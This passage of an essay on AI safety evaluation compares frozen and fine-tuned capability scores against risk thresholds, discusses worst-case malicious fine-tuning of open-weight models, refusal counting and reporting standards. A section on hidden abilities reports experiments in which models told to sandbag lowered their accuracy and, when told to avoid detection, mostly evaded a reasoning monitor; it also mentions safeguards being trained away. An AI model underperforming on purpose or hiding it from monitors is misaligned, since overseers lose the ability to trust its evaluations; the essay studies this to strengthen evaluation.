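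The frozen score may also understate what the model can do. Wang and Heckel's base model scored 0.6% on a mathematics test when it was unprepared and 40.5% after preparation. The models that the developer used to choose the cut-off probably also lost some points by being unprepared, so an evaluator has to check whether the new model lost more than they did.

A simple calculation combines these effects. Let t be the number of points in model A's adapted score that come from tricks useful only on the test. Let u be the number of points that the earlier, borderline models typically lost through lack of preparation. A borderline model would have scored 50 + u if it had been fully prepared, and model A would have scored 58 − t without the tricks. If the update supplies all the preparation that A needed, A has reached the threshold when

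58 − t ≥ 50 + u

or, more simply, when t + u is at most 8. If A gained 2 points from tricks and the earlier models typically lost 3 points, A is over the line. If both figures are 6, it is below the line, although its adapted score is still 58%.

Both corrections make it harder for an adapted model to count as dangerous, so comparing its score directly with a cut-off set on frozen models is usually the cautious choice. But if training also teaches harmful skills the test doesn't cover, even the adapted score could understate the danger.

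Comparing A's frozen 42% with the 50% cut-off can also cause the opposite error. If lack of preparation lowered A's score by 16 points and the earlier models' scores by only 3, A would score 58% with preparation, and the equivalent cut-off would be 53%. A would then be 5 points above the cut-off, but its frozen score places it 8 points below.

A linking formula only matches positions within a group of models, so converting a safety cut-off with one can change how much harmful ability the cut-off allows. For the invented group of models in the discussion of score conversion, a frozen score of 50% corresponds to an adapted score of 63%, and a converted cut-off would put model A safely below the line. But if the update makes every model more dangerous, a borderline model that goes from 50% to 63% has become more dangerous too, and a cut-off of 63% allows more harmful ability than the policy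 intended. This is acceptable when ranking models against each other, but a safety threshold is supposed to mark a fixed level of harm.

The evaluator can estimate t by giving the adapted model a second test of the same ability, written by different designers in a different format. If the model gains 16 points on the original test and 3 on a comparable new one, most of the gain is probably specific to the original. Tasks that resemble the harm in question but use safe substitutes provide stronger evidence. For example, one group of novices could attempt harmless laboratory tasks with help from the frozen model, and another group with help from the adapted one. These studies are slow and expensive, but they measure the ability that the threshold describes.

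Chance also affects scores. On a test with 100 items, a model whose long-run score is 50% would get 42% or less about one time in 15. To be confident that a model is below the cut-off, a developer needs more items or a gap larger than 8 points.

### Matching the score to the decision

These are the scores that bear on some common decisions about model A, depending on who can change the weights and with what:

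| Decision | Who could update the weights | Score to compare with the threshold | Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell access to a fixed model | Only the developer | Frozen score with the best harness and few refusals | 42%, if the test met these conditions |
| Offer a fine-tuning service | Customers, within the service's limits | Highest score reached through the service | Unknown until someone tests the service |
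| Sell a product that learns in use | The product, from its users' data | Highest score expected before the next assessment | 42% plus the expected growth |
| Release the weights | Anyone with enough skill and hardware | Highest score that outsiders could plausibly reach | At least 58% |
| Decide how well to guard the weights | Anyone who steals them | The same as for a release | At least 58% |

For a fixed hosted model, the frozen score is the right one for deciding how to protect against misuse by customers. It should still come from serious testing, with as much computation as a determined customer could buy, because extra attempts can sometimes substitute for updating the model. The same model can have a low score for one decision and a high score for another, so Model A's developer could reasonably conclude that customers won't reach 50% but that someone who stole the model could.

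The developer's own staff can also update the weights. This matters most for thresholds about automating AI research, where the main concern is what happens inside the company. Google DeepMind points out that, for most capabilities, outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than the evaluators did. It doesn't expect this for AI research, because it already works as hard as anyone to speed up its own research, so it may use its actual research progress as evidence alongside test scores.

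With a fine-tuning service, the evaluator should act as a hostile customer and try to reach the adapted score through the service itself. Limits on data, training time and methods may keep the score well below 58%, and filters may reject harmful training material. The 58% isn't relevant if the update needs direct access to the model's internal layers that the service doesn't offer. But customers might have better data than the evaluator and score above 58%. Anthropic warned in 2025 that unmoderated fine-tuning could make it difficult or impossible for a model's safeguards to pass testing, because customers could probably train them away easily. A fine-tuning service can therefore increase the danger even if it doesn't raise the model's score.

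For a product that learns in use, one test before release isn't enough. Suppose that the product's score grows by up to g points a month and the developer tests it every m months. To catch it before it reaches a cut-off T, the developer has to act at

alert level = T − gm

With a cut-off of 50%, a score that grows by 2 points a month and tests three months apart, the alert level is 44%, so Model A, at 42%, can start work without extra safeguards. If the tests are six months apart, the alert level falls to 38%, and Model A needs attention before its release. Allowing for chance error in each test would lower the alert level further.

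Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have a similar purpose, and the company says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress is too fast for its safety buffer. For a learning product, g is hard to estimate because it may depend on the customer, and a hostile customer could choose what the product learns from. If every customer has a separate copy, the developer should estimate the growth of the most dangerous copy, not the average one.

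Releasing the weights requires the highest estimate, because the developer can't take them back and the 58% comes from one procedure, which somebody else may improve next year. The number of people who could run the procedure also matters. Many small groups could afford an update that costs $500, but not one that needs a large cluster and a team of specialists. Stolen or open weights remain available, however, so more groups may be able to run the expensive update as its cost falls.

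### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out a test of this kind before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know what a skilled attacker might achieve with the weights, and the released model's ordinary score was not enough to show this. The training used reinforcement learning on tasks in each area, with web browsing for biology and a programming environment for cybersecurity.

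The researchers compared the trained versions with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. Even after the training, gpt-oss did worse than o3. The researchers also compared it with open-weight models that people could already download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. They found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public, but didn't substantially advance them. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the model.

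Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is sensible because it avoids having to decide what the old cut-off means for an adapted model. It sets an adapted score beside a frozen one, which would be unfair in an ordinary ranking. Here it strengthens the conclusion, because training aimed at the tested areas should, if anything, favour gpt-oss. If gpt-oss still scores lower than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the threshold on wider evidence, it is probably below the threshold too.

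That argument depends on OpenAI having been right about o3 and on the tests covering the relevant skills. A specialised model could be worse than o3 on average but better at the one step an attacker needs help with.

The comparison with other open models helps estimate how much the release adds to existing danger. It is weaker evidence of safety, because small increases could accumulate over a series of releases. The study may also have overstated the increase, since it gave gpt-oss special training that the rival models did not get. If the same training would have raised their scores as much, gpt-oss would add less danger than the comparison suggested.

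OpenAI knows more about training its models than most attackers do and had the equipment to do it well, so the study is a good estimate of the worst case in mid-2025, but it can't be a permanent upper limit. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's results with *TTT-Discover*, a method that nobody had published when OpenAI made its decision. Outsiders were therefore getting more from the same weights about five months later, as OpenAI's description of elicitation as a lower bound would suggest. Their problems had nothing to do with weapons, so this doesn't show that the release was a mistake.

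### Whether to err towards the higher score

An evaluator will often have both 42% and 58% and no good estimate of how much of the difference is real. The case for acting on 58% is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the harmful ability, M the cost of missing it and R the cost of restricting a harmless model. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when

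p > R / (R + M)

If missing the danger is 20 times as bad as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict the model whenever p is above about 5%. The harms in these frameworks are extreme. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the developer releases the weights, M should also include the loss of any chance to correct the mistake.

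Developers have partly accepted this reasoning. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. The company accepted that it might apply stronger safeguards for a long time to models that hadn't been shown to be close to the threshold.

But R is not small, and its size depends on what the threshold triggers. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Filters against biological misuse can also block legitimate researchers, who lose more if the model is useful to them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's original policy required the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has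 specified adequate safeguards. A test score inflated by a few points of puzzle-solving technique would be a poor reason to halt development.

A more basic objection is that a threshold is uninformative if nearly every model crosses it. Suppose the same update adds 16 points to most models from the past two years. Many models already in use would then exceed 50%, and the threshold would no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Staff would probably dismiss the alarms. If people had widely adapted those older models without causing harm, that would be some evidence that 50% is too low for adapted scores, although few of those people may have been trying to cause harm.

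Google DeepMind allows itself to move an alert threshold when a model reaches it but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risks remain acceptable. This is reasonable when new evidence shows that the old threshold was wrong for adapted models. It would be much less convincing if the company moved the threshold only after a model had crossed it, without independent evidence of the model's real ability. Setting a separate threshold for adapted models in advance would make the decision easier to trust.

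Using the highest score can also discourage evaluators from looking for it. Suppose two companies have identical models that score 42% frozen. One spends a month on fine-tuning, finds that its model can reach 58%, and has to add safeguards. The other doesn't try and releases its model on schedule. A common minimum standard for elicitation, such as the EU Code's requirement to match realistic attackers, would reduce the advantage of not trying, if someone checks whether companies meet it.

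On balance, the higher score is the better default for decisions that can't be reversed, especially releasing weights. If the model is hosted, the developer can limit access while it investigates and relax the limits later, so it doesn't have to either ignore the 58% or declare the threshold crossed. In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out Critical capability for Astra, then gathered evidence for another 25 days before giving the model that designation. Model A's developer could also gather more evidence first, using temporary safeguards while it checks whether the 16 extra points show up on a different test.

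## Reporting frozen and adapted scores together

Developers publish much of their evidence on capability thresholds in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives two scores for the same model on several tests, but the scores differ in how OpenAI counted refusals, not in whether the model's weights changed.

### What recent system cards disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. OpenAI tried different prompts and harnesses, and warns that the results are a lower bound because fine-tuning, among other things, could raise them. The card's capability assessment doesn't describe any variant of Astra trained for a particular test or report any adapted scores.

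A few of the tests give Astra data to learn from. In one, it receives 5,000 variants of the shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, with measurements of how well each one packages its contents. It then has to rank 1,100 new variants. Astra has a programming environment, so it can fit a small statistical model to the data while its own weights stay fixed. Its score of 0.528, where 1 is a perfect ranking, is therefore a frozen score. OpenAI's provisional threshold is 0.6, so even a modest gain from fine-tuning Astra on the 5,000 examples could bring it up to the threshold. On another test, where Astra predicts how well certain coronaviruses enter cells, its best-scoring version reached 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75, so fine-tuning would have to add far more to close the gap.

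OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments". An adapted score should carry the same kind of label, so that readers know whether the developer used it to assess a threshold or only reported it.

A model's name doesn't reliably identify its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. If they scored differently on a biology test, the safeguards would be the likely reason. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, lists in its contents at least six biology tests that were also run on Astra. Comparing its scores with Astra's would show the effect of specialised training only if both models started from the same weights, so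 a report has to name the starting checkpoint.

The report should also mention any earlier training on the same kind of task, since this helps readers interpret the frozen score. OpenAI disclosed in its system card for GPT-5.2 that two tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions came from the same data as the model's training, and so didn't show how it would handle new attacks. For Astra's tests against known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data.

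### Two scores that differ in refusals

Safety training makes a model refuse some dangerous questions it could answer, which lowers its score on a capability test. OpenAI reports one score with refusals counted as wrong and another with refusals counted as right. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, instead leaves refused questions out. If s is the score with refusals counted as wrong and r is the share of questions refused, leaving them out gives

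s / (1 − r)

The table applies SecureBio's method to Astra's scores on the four tests for the High threshold in biology. OpenAI published the other figures.

| Test | Threshold | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
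| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

How refusals are counted changes the result only on the tacit-knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn by doing the work. Astra's scores correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. Astra is below the threshold if refusals count as wrong and above it under the other two methods.

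Counting refusals as correct gives a cautious upper bound, but the bound becomes less useful as a model refuses more. A model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's large jumps on these tests mostly to its safety training rather than greater ability.

A better solution is to test a version that rarely refuses, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only". OpenAI did this for several tests of the Critical threshold in biology. The helpful-only version scored slightly higher than the ordinary one at predicting cell entry (0.45 against 0.42) but lower at predicting the effects of changes to a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Removing refusals doesn't reliably raise a score, so it makes sense to run both versions.

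SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of the same checkpoint that have different safeguards. On a test of virology knowledge, all four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions they answered. When asked for help evading DNA order screening, one early variant refused 2.1% of the time, while those with full safeguards always refused. SecureBio explains beside the knowledge scores that they cover only the questions the model answered and don't measure the help users could get under production safeguards. An adapted score needs a similar note saying who could run the update.

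### Abilities a frozen score may hide

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told its models to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. That drop of about 16 points is as large as model A's adaptation gain in the worked example. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

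Astra did this because it was instructed to, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags unprompted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, still worries about sandbagging in the newer model's biology results, partly because OpenAI found more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

Training a copy of the model on correct answers is one way to look for hidden ability. If its score rises sharply after very few examples, the model may already have been able to answer the questions, or it may have learned only the format. A sham update would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the frozen score understated what the model could do, which is useful to know even if nobody plans to sell an adapted version.

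### What reporting standards ask for

STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state which model version they tested, which safeguards were active and which elicitation methods they used. It covers disclosure and doesn't require fine-tuning, so a company could follow it closely and still publish only frozen scores. The EU Code's requirement to match realistic attackers is more demanding.

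Outside evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, for transparent independent assessments. SecureBio reviews its work on GPT-6.2 Astra against that standard in its full technical report. SecureBio took suggestions from OpenAI on how to bring out the model's abilities but kept control of the method.

ARC Prize tests reasoning models at several levels of effort, and it promises to say so and explain why if it doesn't publish the results for one of them. The same rule would suit any of these documents. A developer that hasn't adapted its model should write "not tested" in the row for the adapted score, because leaving out the row lets readers assume that an update would make no difference.

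### A model results table

Suppose a developer tests an invented model C on 200 tasks, each of which comes with a few solved examples. Its safety policy calls for closer study at 50%. This is what a full report of the result could look like:

| What to report | Model C | The decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The release checkpoint, in a version that rarely refuses | A safety team can check that the test covered the weights it plans to release. |
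| Frozen score | 48% (96 of 200) | A customer who can't change the weights can compare C with other frozen models. |
| Compute-matched frozen score | 52% (104 of 200), by a vote over 41 answers | A buyer can decide whether to pay for training or for more attempts. |
| Adapted score | 58% (116 of 200) | The developer can judge what outsiders might reach if it releases the weights. |
| Data for the update | The solved examples supplied with each task | An evaluator can decide whether people or rival models had the same material. |
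| Feedback | The correct outputs of those examples, and nothing from the test answers | A manager can check whether the real job would provide the same feedback. |
| Resets | Back to the starting weights after every task | A forecaster can tell that the score leaves out any learning across tasks. |
| Cost of the update | 30,000 training tokens and two minutes on one processor per task | A risk assessor can estimate how many people could afford to repeat it. |
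| Configurations tried | 12, compared on 100 separate practice tasks | A reviewer can decide whether the developer tried hard enough to rely on the result. |

The control's 41 answers are the original plus 40 more. The update uses low-rank training, which takes about twice as many operations per token as generating text. Its 30,000 training tokens therefore take about as many operations as generating 60,000 tokens, or 40 answers of 1,500 tokens each. When space allows, the table should also include a note that the control and the update are matched by operations, not by time or money.

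The row on configurations helps readers judge how far to trust the 58%. Suppose all 12 configurations were equally good, and chance moved each score up or down by about 2 points. The best of the 12 would still beat the average by about 3.3 points. Choosing the configuration on separate practice tasks keeps most of this luck out of the final score. Frozen scores have the same problem when a developer picks the best of several settings. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI notes that each score is the maximum at any level of reasoning effort, so readers can expect a little of this bias.

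Developers already report results for some frozen tests at more than one budget. On a test of analysing software without its source code, OpenAI scored Astra at 88.0% on single attempts and 99.2% when success on any of four attempts counted. The token count for the second score included all four attempts. This shows that a developer can report the effect of extra attempts without much trouble, but it isn't a compute-matched control, because there is no adapted run to match.

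### The gain and its uncertainty

The same 200 tasks produced both the frozen and the adapted score, so the gain depends only on the tasks where the two runs differed. Model C solved 86 tasks in both runs and failed 74 in both. It solved 30 only after adaptation and 10 only before. Let b be the first of those last two numbers, c the second and n the total. The gain is

(b − c)/n = (30 − 10)/200 = 10 points

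To find its standard error, give each task a value of 1 if only the adapted run solved it, −1 if only the frozen run did and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the gain, and their variance is (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 400/200) / 200 ≈ 3.1 points

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for the 10-point gain is about 4 to 16 points. If the frozen and adapted scores came from separate sets of 200 tasks, the interval would run from nearly zero to almost 20.

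Readers can't work out the paired interval from 48% and 58% alone. If 70 tasks had changed from wrong to right and 50 from right to wrong, both scores would be the same, but the standard error would be 5.4 points and the interval would include zero. A report should therefore give b and c, which also show how often the update did harm. A company that already relies on the frozen model may care more about the 10 tasks it would lose than about the average gain. When few tasks change, an exact binomial calculation is safer than this formula.

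The comparison with the compute-matched control needs its own confidence interval. Suppose the adapted run solved 28 tasks that the control failed, and failed 16 that the control solved. The difference is 6 points with a standard error of 3.3, so the interval runs from slightly below zero to about 12 points. Model C's developer has good evidence that the whole procedure raised the score, but only weak evidence that changing the weights was better than taking more attempts. With 800 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would be about 3 to 9 points, which would be good evidence that changing the weights was better.

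These intervals assume that results on different tasks are independent, which is reasonable for model C because it trains afresh on each one. If one update served all 200 tasks, the developer would have to repeat it several times to see how much the gain depends on luck in the training. If the gain varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for a single run would rise to

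√(3.1² + 2²) ≈ 3.7 points

and the interval would widen to about 3 to 17.

### Selective quotation

Publishing two scores lets people quote whichever one suits them. A salesperson can quote 58%, and a company that wants to avoid safeguards can quote 48%. It is also easy to quote a score without its footnote, such as the one in which OpenAI mentioned the changed settings behind Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

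But a developer that runs both tests and publishes only one score is still choosing between them, and outsiders can't see the score it left out. If both scores are public, a rival or a journalist can at least correct a misleading quotation.

The developer can also make misquotation harder. It can decide before the test which score will answer which question, such as the frozen score for rankings and the adapted one for releasing weights. It can also put everything needed into one sentence:

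Model C solved 48% of tasks with fixed weights, 52% with extra attempts, and 58% after training on each task's examples. The score after training was 10 points higher than the score with fixed weights (95% interval 4 to 16).

People will still quote only part of that sentence. Changing how leaderboards show scores would probably help more than careful wording, because many readers see a score there first. Leaderboards could put frozen and adapted scores in separate columns and rank models only within a column. Independent testing also takes away some of the developer's control over which results are reported. ARC Prize doesn't withhold, edit or delay results at a sponsor's request, and it publishes results for an unreleased model no later than 30 days after the model's public release.

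### Results that could help attackers

An attacker may learn from an adapted score on a dangerous test that training is worth the effort, and a full account of the update would almost amount to instructions. This objection is serious when the weights are already public. If two minutes of training per task turned a harmless open model into a dangerous one, the cost row in the table would show attackers how easily they could do the same.

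However, a developer can publish most of the table without revealing the training recipe. Developers already divide their findings this way. When Astra found new flaws in a browser and an operating system, OpenAI published the results and the hours they took but withheld the product names, configurations and attack details. It also keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards, and showed its detailed biological threat scenarios only to selected outside experts. A developer could similarly publish the scores, the gain and a rough cost, and give the training data and settings to an evaluator it trusts.

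Delaying publication is sometimes justified as well. In October 2026, SecureBio told OpenAI that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help with evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request, and SecureBio published the finding in December, after the model's release. Developers can't fix open weights this way once people have downloaded them, so they may have to warn the authorities first and publish only their conclusion about the threshold.

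Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check a result they can't repeat. The reasons for secrecy are weaker for closed models, since customers can't run an update that needs access to the weights and the score alone helps them little. Sparing the developer embarrassment is not a security reason for hiding a score.

### Cost, and updates nobody has tried

Good adaptation takes skilled people and a lot of computing, which a small evaluator may be unable to afford. A model like C needs only a modest amount of computing: trying twelve configurations on 100 practice tasks, then running one on the 200 test tasks, takes about 47 processor-hours at two minutes per task. A frontier model would need far more, but OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated jailbreak testing for Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 processor, not counting the models that carried out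 the attacks. An adaptation study could use a thousand times as many processor-hours as model C's and still use less than a quarter of that. Large developers can pay for this work if they consider it important, and they can offer access or computing time to evaluators who can't.

The skilled labour is probably getting cheaper too. In one of OpenAI's tests of AI research ability, an AI agent gets a small open model, one processor and five hours to improve the model's score on a benchmark by training it. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be the first model it has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Such an agent could run many configurations a human team has no time for. It could do the same for outsiders who have a model's weights, which is another reason for the developer to try them first.

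No developer can try every possible update, so an adapted score never shows the most a model can do. Frozen scores have the same limitation, as OpenAI acknowledges in its warning about lower bounds, but developers still publish them. The developer can help readers judge how much improvement might remain by reporting the best practice score as the search progressed. If model C's gain on the practice tasks was 6 points after three configurations, 9 after six and still 9 after twelve, more tuning of the same method would probably add little. If the gain was still rising at the twelfth, 58% is probably too low. In either case, a new method could still do much better.

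A dated, correctable report is the best protection against that. In the first month after release, OpenAI used the public change log in its card for Astra to correct health scores affected by a misconfigured test and to add results from updated alignment tests. A developer could add a new adapted score in the same way when someone finds a stronger update, and keep the old score so that readers can see how much the estimate has changed.
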